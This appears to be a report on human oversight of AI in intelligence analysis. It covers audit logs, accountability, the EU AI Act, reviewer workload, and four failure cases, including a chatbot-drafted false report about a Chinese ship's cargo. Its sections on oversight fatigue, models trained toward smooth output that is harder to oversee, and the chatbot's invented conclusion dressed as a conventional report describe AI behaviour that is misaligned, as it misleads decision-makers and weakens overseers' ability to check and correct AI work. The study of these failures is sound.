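| A log | Nobody can tell which version of the model wrote last month's draft |
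| Power to suspend the tool | The office can no longer do the work without it |

Access is a particular problem in intelligence work because agencies restrict many reports to a few named readers. If a model can search files that an analyst can't open, she can't check what it took from them. The office could limit the model to files the analyst may read, but the model would then miss some evidence. Alternatively, the office could send the draft to a reviewer with the right clearance.

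A second review adds little if the second reviewer relies on the first. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, the European Union's AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the overseer should not be someone who benefits when an output is approved. A manager whose unit has to publish 50 reports a month is a poor choice to approve them.

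*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that reviewers who look at overall results need a record of what a system did, not of what it predicted. For an agent, that means the searches it ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. For a drafting model, the log should hold the model version, the instructions, the documents it received, the output and the analyst's changes. The surrounding software, not the model, should write this log.

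*After the Intelligence Cycle*, an article in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable, auditable log of the analysis. The log would keep the rival hypotheses and doubts about sources that reports usually leave out, which would help anyone who later has to trace a mistake. But a minister with ten minutes to read still needs a conclusion, and analysts may write down fewer tentative ideas if they know others will read the ones they discard.

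The office should decide in advance who can suspend a tool and on what evidence. For instance, the duty officer might stop the translation of one dialect after three serious errors in a week and leave the other languages running. This only works if the office still employs someone who can read that dialect.

### Who answers for what

Martin's idea of intelligence as delegation also applies inside an agency. An agency that hands part of its work to a model must still answer to ministers for all of that work.

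Suppose a model reads draughts that one port records in feet as if they were metres. An assessment repeats the error, a minister has the ship boarded, and inspectors find only wheat. An inquiry could put a different question to each person or organisation in the chain:

| | Answers for | Question for the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing the model and disclosing its known limits | Did the documentation disclose that all the test records were metric? |
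| Deploying agency | Choosing the task, testing the model on its own material, staffing the review | Did it test the model on records from this port? |
| Analyst | Her judgement, and the checks she had the means to make | Did she open the port record that she cited? |
| Reviewer | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Did he ask which single fact the accusation depended on? |
| Decision-maker | The action, and asking how firm the evidence is | Did she order the boarding although the report expressed low confidence? |

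The answer to several of these questions may be no. In the bank-loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants had to divide 100 points of responsibility between two team members, but an inquiry does not have to divide a fixed total. The analyst's failure to open the port record does not make the agency's missing test any less serious.

The phrase "the checks she had the means to make" matters most when an agency is tempted to blame the last person to handle the output. If the agency allowed her three minutes per ship, it should be accountable for the check she didn't make. Hughes and colleagues likewise leave the evaluation of error rates to the body that produces the assessment, and expect its analysts to account for a model's limits in their conclusions.

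### What to tell the person who receives the report

The decision-maker usually knows least about the model. In a 2024 study for the Alan Turing Institute, Hughes and colleagues examined what decision-makers need. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. Over seven months, the researchers held interviews and focus groups across government and ran a simulated scenario with senior officials.

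The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly. They had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes, which is reasonable because an office can test identification far more easily. They were also more willing to trust an AI-derived finding when a non-AI source supported it. This is a good rule only if the finding and the source do not rely on the same intercept.

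Hughes and colleagues recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts, issue standard wording for AI's limitations and a threshold for when to mention AI. Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, and figures on the model's performance should be available on request. A report might state that a model translated four of the eleven intercepts and that a linguist has checked two of the four. A reader could then ask for the model's error rate on the dialect in those intercepts.

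They also proposed basic training for decision-makers and their staff, and short optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings. A formal accreditation programme would set minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and each organisation would test a system for its own problem. These proposals were based on what officials wanted, and the study did not establish that briefings improve ministers' decisions. Experiments on explanations give some reason for caution, because people often became more willing to accept an output without becoming better at judging it.

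Not using AI also carries a risk. Hughes and colleagues point out that British analysts have a professional duty of comprehensive coverage, and that an office that ignores these tools may miss patterns in material nobody has time to read. An office that suspends a model should therefore tell its readers what it has stopped covering.

### Proposals from intelligence professionals

In June 2026 Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that generative AI has become a co-author of analytic reasoning. Earlier technology mostly changed how much material reached analysts, but a language model affects how they frame the problem and which explanations they consider, and it can do so at every stage of the work.

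Debora Pfaff wants products to separate AI contributions from human ones and to describe the prompts used. She recommends that agencies enforce dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis, and use several models alongside human judgement so that analysts do not all converge on one answer. She also recommends training in the limits of AI, and audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews to examine where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

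It is hard to separate the analyst's contribution from the model's. If an analyst asks a model for five explanations of a general's dismissal, rejects four and rewrites the last, the model has influenced her whole draft even though it wrote none of the sentences. A label on the finished text would not show this influence. A reviewer could see it in a saved copy of her prompts and the model's replies, and could then ask whether she had considered a sixth explanation.

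In September 2026 the journal published further essays on the subject by Martin, on delegation, and by Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence. Edmondson's *Judgment Under Tempo* argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable products can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Because this rarely causes an immediate error, an office may not notice it until the habit is widespread. Edmondson recommends that analysts explicitly choose a "posture". An office could apply this by having them mark each product as either a quick reading of the day's reports or a considered judgement.

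These essays present arguments rather than experiments, but research elsewhere bears on some of the same ideas:

| Proposal | Related evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the output | Buçinca and colleagues tested this among other forcing designs. Together the designs led to more correct answers when the AI was wrong, with little change in overall accuracy |
| Teach people about AI's limits | In the study by Ventura and colleagues, a general warning about a model's weakness did little to calibrate trust |
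| Give feedback on each case | Shaw and Nave found that people rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback and payment together |
| Consult several models | Sánchez found that models from six laboratories tended to fail on the same questions |
| Plant errors in the output | Wiles and colleagues used planted errors to measure review, but did not test whether planting them improves it |

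None of the participants in these experiments were intelligence analysts, but the results suggest that an office with a limited budget should pay for feedback on real cases before a second model or a course on hallucinations. There is less evidence for Debora Pfaff's proposals to mark contributions and audit mistakes. Auditing is still worth adopting, because an office without a log cannot find out whether its other measures work.

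### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The developer, or "provider", must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand what it can and can't do and watch for anomalies. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The provider must enable them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

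Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and the legislative history does not explain why lawmakers chose it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the uneven division of duties between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Over-reliance also depends on design and setting, which a rule focused on providers does not adequately address. For instance, a provider that puts a warning on the screen still cannot shorten an agency's alert queue.

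Awareness is also hard to enforce and may not achieve much. The students in Skitka's simulated flights knew their aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 26 of the Act imposes a more useful duty, requiring the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

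Even then, the duty will not cover most analysts who use these models. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so the duty will usually not apply to a bank's fraud model either. Police and border analysts are more likely to come under the Act, and a system built for an intelligence service loses the exclusion if a police force uses it for ordinary criminal investigations.

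In the United States, Directive 203 applies to an analytic product whether or not a model helped write it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It concerns weapons, so it does not cover a model that only summarises reports, even if the summary helps someone choose a target.

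A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 barred national security agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without a warning that readers would recognise. The warning was meant for products like the CIA's first AI-generated report. The Trump administration has since revised much of federal AI policy, so an agency would need to confirm which parts of the framework still apply to it.

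British agencies disclose little about how they use AI. Privacy International, a campaign group, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) that the agencies probably use it to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, with few guardrails. Exemptions can free them from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The group also finds serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on surveillance by the agencies.

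Privacy International relied on leaked documents, procurement notices, public statements and assumptions drawn from other countries, so its account of what the agencies do is partly guesswork. Its legal findings are better supported, but an agency that is exempt from general law may still have internal rules. Because the agencies are secretive, it is also hard to tell from outside whether they have adopted what Hughes and colleagues recommended in 2024. The laws that Privacy International examined mainly protect the people whose data the agencies collect, so an agency could comply with all of them and still give its analysts too little time to check a translation.

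### When people cannot supervise the system

Rules on human oversight may do harm if people can't do what the rules assume. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. He argued that the policies then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human reviewer. The reviewer is also easy to blame if something goes wrong.

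Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, where they say "oversight degrades the overseer." The user has to pursue her own task while approving the agent's steps, following its plan and anticipating problems. The agent produces material faster than she can read it, and after enough approval requests she stops checking them closely. Her skills also fade because the agent does the work that used to exercise them.

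Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over in the rare, difficult cases that demand the most skill. An analyst who has spent three years approving a model's translations may be unable to translate an intercept the model cannot handle, and a new recruit may never learn how. Debora Pfaff has a similar worry about drafting, because junior analysts develop judgement partly by discussing drafts with mentors, and a model can replace those discussions.

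The evidence for skill loss is suggestive but thin. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites software developers who felt distant from the code they had to review, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows how much an analyst's judgement declines over several years, or how quickly practice would restore it.

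They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate a model. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. An agency that uses approvals to improve its own model should use only those that somebody has checked independently.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, argues that properly verifying a general-purpose model's output means repeating the work, because the model automates the analysis itself. Proper oversight therefore cancels the savings from using the model, even if reviewers never tire.

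That conclusion is too strong for many tasks. If an analyst takes an hour to write a summary and 25 minutes to check the model's version, the model still saves 35 minutes. The argument applies fully when the reviewer has to look for omissions, because she may need to read all forty reports to find what the summary left out. It is also strong for judgements about motives, because following the model's reasoning closely enough to challenge it takes nearly as long as reasoning from scratch.

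Mitchell and colleagues argue that using an AI agent differs from using a search engine because the user has to authorise actions as they happen instead of evaluating returned documents. The difference is real, but people may still adapt to agents as they did to search engines, as some expect. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County showed that human review can be more than nominal, but reviewers seem to need information of their own.

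Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and audit logs help, but disagree with those who expect them to solve the problem, because no interface can cure the fatigue of approving prompts all day. They recommend breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and regular practice without AI, but do not specify how much practice is enough. They would also use planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a rest or retraining, though they warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may turn it into a performance target. If analysts expect missed errors to count against them for promotion, they have a reason to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

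Another reply is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer partly that regulations and safety frameworks still require it. This is a weak response to Green, who objects that such requirements exist without evidence that people can meet them. Their stronger answer is that users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output, so training on their preferences could produce models that are harder to oversee.

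Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to open that justification to public review. An intelligence agency could not publish all of this, but it could submit the evidence to an inspector or a parliamentary committee with the right clearances. If a trial showed that reviewers caught only 30 per cent of planted errors, the agency would have to narrow the model's task, improve the review or do without the model, rather than just add a reviewer's name to the form.

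### How much six reviewers can check

Before an agency promises that people will review a model's output, it should work out how many outputs they can review:

share reviewed = reviewers × minutes each has for review / (outputs × minutes per check)

Suppose a model writes 240 summaries a day and a proper check takes 25 minutes. The office has six reviewers, each with five hours a day for this work after meetings and other duties. Together they have 1,800 minutes a day, enough to check 72 summaries, or 30 per cent. Reviewing everything would take 20 people. If each reviewer also spends half a day a week working without the model to keep up her skills, the six can check about 65 summaries a day, or 27 per cent.

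If the office requires a signature on all 240 summaries anyway, even the full 1,800 minutes allow only seven and a half minutes for each. The log will record every one as reviewed, although nobody has had time to check any of them properly.

The office could instead set priorities. If 20 of the day's summaries feed reports for ministers, reviewers can check all 20 and, if there are no practice sessions, a random 52 of the other 220. Suppose 4 per cent of those 220, or about nine a day, contain a serious error. Even if reviewers caught every error in the summaries they checked, they would find only about two of the nine, and about seven would go out. Over a week, though, the 260 random checks would give the office a fair estimate of the error rate and a chance to notice if it rose.

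Making each check quicker could help more than hiring. If every claim came with a page number and the relevant sentence, and a proper check then took ten minutes, the same six people could review 180 summaries a day, or 75 per cent of the total. This assumes that the quicker check would catch as many errors. For the remaining 60, the office could hire two more reviewers, generate fewer summaries, or send them out marked as unreviewed.

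## Tracing failures: four cases

When an error gets past review, an investigator can trace the claim back from the action it led to until she finds the first point at which it was wrong. She then works forward and asks, at each handover, whether the next person had evidence against the claim and time to look at it. The person who introduced an error is often not the one best placed to stop it. A commander may have no means of checking a false report that an earlier reviewer could have checked by opening the source.

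Two of the cases below date from 2026, and what the public knows about them comes mostly from journalists and unnamed officials. The other two date from 1988 and 2003, and official inquiries examined both.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false.

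According to CNN's four unnamed sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying the components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the mistake.

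Later accounts differ on who caught the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations command analyst. But CNN's text, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), says that "officials" "dug deeper" and learned that AI had helped to generate the report. CNN mentions the analyst only as the report's author, so The Jerusalem Post seems to have misread the sentence. Keating's *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) points out that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the officials discovered the error.

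The error apparently began with the chatbot's answer about the cargo, and it could have happened in at least three ways. The model may have invented an item, which anyone who opened the manifest could have noticed. It may have mistaken an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one, which an engineer would be more likely to spot. Or it may have linked this ship to a secret report about another. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the conclusion as made up, but CNN's description fits all three possibilities.

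Using AI to format the report may have done as much harm as the wrong answer. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such products tend to assume that an analyst has compared the sources. If the report had shown where its central claim came from, they would have seen that a chatbot had inferred it, and could have asked for the relevant line of the manifest. Under the checking rule, a claim that could lead US forces to board a ship from a nuclear-armed country justifies many hours of checking, even if it is very probably true.

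Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the basis for it.

Human review stopped the operation, but very late. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them. Nobody has published a count of those errors, so one late success is weak evidence that review usually works.

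CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source, and nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. A Pentagon official quoted in Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) said the department was committed to rigorous verification but declined to discuss specific intelligence reports. It is also unknown whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so other offices can't tell whether they use the same tool.

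Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the strike on Minab, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators want tradecraft standards to ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors. No agency that uses AI could guarantee that. A more realistic rule would bar anyone from planning an operation around an AI-derived claim until a second person has opened the source.

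The senators also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the 2024 memorandum behind the rule that intelligence based solely on AI outputs must carry a warning. Even that rule might not have covered the ship report, because an analyst had compiled it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southeastern Iran. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) puts the reported toll at 175 or more people, about 120 of them children. Keating reports more than 150 dead, most of them children. These figures are compatible, but some accounts mention only the 120, which is an estimate of the children killed, not the total.

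US investigators considered American forces probably responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises their findings, as reported by the Los Angeles Times. The United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the military's official database for developing targets, so the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

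According to The Decoder's headline, the note identified the site as a school, but the article mentions only "changes". An inquiry would need the note's exact wording. A note that identified a school should have taken the building off any target list, while a note about a new wall or entrance would only have been a reason to look again.

The central target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The New York Times reported that the imagery of the school was seven years old. The error therefore began in the records, years before the war.

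Much less is known about the AI system's role. The Decoder cites earlier reports claiming that Anthropic's Claude model was embedded in Palantir's Maven Smart System and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled US forces to strike 1,000 targets that day. Neither account establishes that the model selected the school, or that anyone skipped a check because the model had recommended it. Keating considers outdated data the likely cause and treats Maven's role as an open question.

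Suppose Maven recommended the school because the official database listed it as a naval facility. A model that read the database perfectly would have made the same recommendation, and so would an officer using a printed copy. AI could still have contributed by producing more targets than people could review, though this is conjecture.

Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed targets before the operations. It is unclear whether anyone began target vetting, an optional check of the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If a look at recent imagery takes ten minutes per target, 21 people could cover 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day. So the number of targets alone would not be a good excuse for skipping this check,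 although a quick look might not have been enough to recognise a school.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

More automation might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person. Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes recommendations. Palantir may have added this safeguard to catch bad data from elsewhere, so the upgrade does not prove that Maven caused the strike. The upgrade will miss a note like the one from 2019 if Maven cannot search the tool that holds it.

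### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew rejected correct output from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

Aegis gave the crew the aircraft's altitude, speed and transponder codes, and they had to work out what it was. The ship's tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending. One of them also reported a military code associated with F-14s. The inquiry thought he had probably left his equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, and picked up a signal from another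 aircraft there.

The crew disregarded correct information about the airliner but believed a signal that probably came from a different aircraft. The inquiry concluded that after the report of a military code, stress and the expectation of an attack led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to match. It called this "scenario fulfillment".

The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, but his ship was not in the gun battle.

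A better display might have prevented the error. The large screens on the *Vincennes* did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive figures to see whether an aircraft was climbing. In his review of the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended studying ways to show this on the large screens.

The reason the crew reported a descent remains uncertain. Later analysts have suggested that the airliner's track number changed during the flight and that the system reassigned the old number to a US aircraft descending elsewhere. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If this happened, the crew members who reported a descent were relying on the system rather than rejecting it.

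### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

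Several earlier decisions had made it harder for the crew to recognise the mistake. The system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world rather than the threat in Iraq. Training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to wider information about friendly air traffic.

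In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate was dangerous. If the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and about 69 per cent of its alarms would have been right. At one sortie in 1,000, there would have been 41 false alarms, and only 18 per cent would have been right. These error rates are invented, but crews needed a realistic estimate of the actual rate to know how far to rely on an alarm.

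The panel also noted that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and wondered why nobody had fixed it. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, which the Patriot system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. The inquiries also cannot establish what the crew that shot down the Tornado would have done with another minute. Without a link to the wider air picture, they might have waited and then fired anyway.

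### What "automation bias" explains

The errors differ more than a common label would suggest:

| | Chinese ship | Minab | *Vincennes* | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Yes, on the chatbot's conclusion | Yes, on the target database; unknown for AI | Yes, on a military code probably from another aircraft | Yes, and training encouraged it |
| Under-reliance | No sign | No sign | Yes, on correct altitude data, unless the crew saw another aircraft's data | No sign |
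| Stale data | No sign | Yes, old imagery and an uncorrected record | No | No |
| Missing provenance | Yes, readers did not know about the AI | Yes, the 2019 note was missing from the target database | Yes, the crew could not tell which aircraft had sent the code | Partly, the crew could not see why the Tornado did not reply |
| Lack of time | Unknown for the analyst | Unknown for vetting; not for correcting the database | Yes, under four minutes | Yes, about a minute for the Tornado |

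Automation bias explains an error only if the person could easily have found contrary evidence but, because of the machine's output, did not look for it or disregarded it. Keating calls the Chinese ship case a textbook example, but notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. If the analyst had the manifest available and did not open it because the chatbot's answer seemed complete, the error was automation bias. If the analyst opened it but misunderstood a technical description, the mistake was of a different kind.

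The term does not fit the officers who planned the boarding. As far as anyone has reported, they did not know that AI had helped write the report. They relied on what looked like a colleague's work, and might have done the same if the analyst had invented the cargo without any software.

The term can explain little about Minab until investigators establish what Maven recommended and what people did with the recommendation. Reliance on an outdated database is a much older problem, and anyone using the official records without AI would have faced it too. The opposite term, algorithm aversion, fits the *Vincennes* no better, because the inquiry does not describe a crew that distrusted Aegis, and at least one of the crew's errors came from believing a signal on their equipment.

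The Patriot shootings come closest to automation bias, because crews accepted a wrong classification from a system they had learned to trust. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had little contrary evidence available, and firing was consistent with their training. Kahn and colleagues argue that people concerned about automation bias often blame the software for human error. They make an exception for cases where official procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without critical thinking. Patriot training came close to doing this, so the people who designed it share responsibility with those who fired.

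Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles may similarly have made its crews less alert to false alarms, although neither inquiry tested this.

An investigator who concludes that automation bias caused an error should therefore be able to name the evidence the person ignored. If she can't, she should keep looking for the cause, because the usual remedy for automation bias is to train the user. Training might have helped the analyst who questioned the chatbot, but it would not have moved the 2019 note into the target database or repaired the Tornado's transponder.
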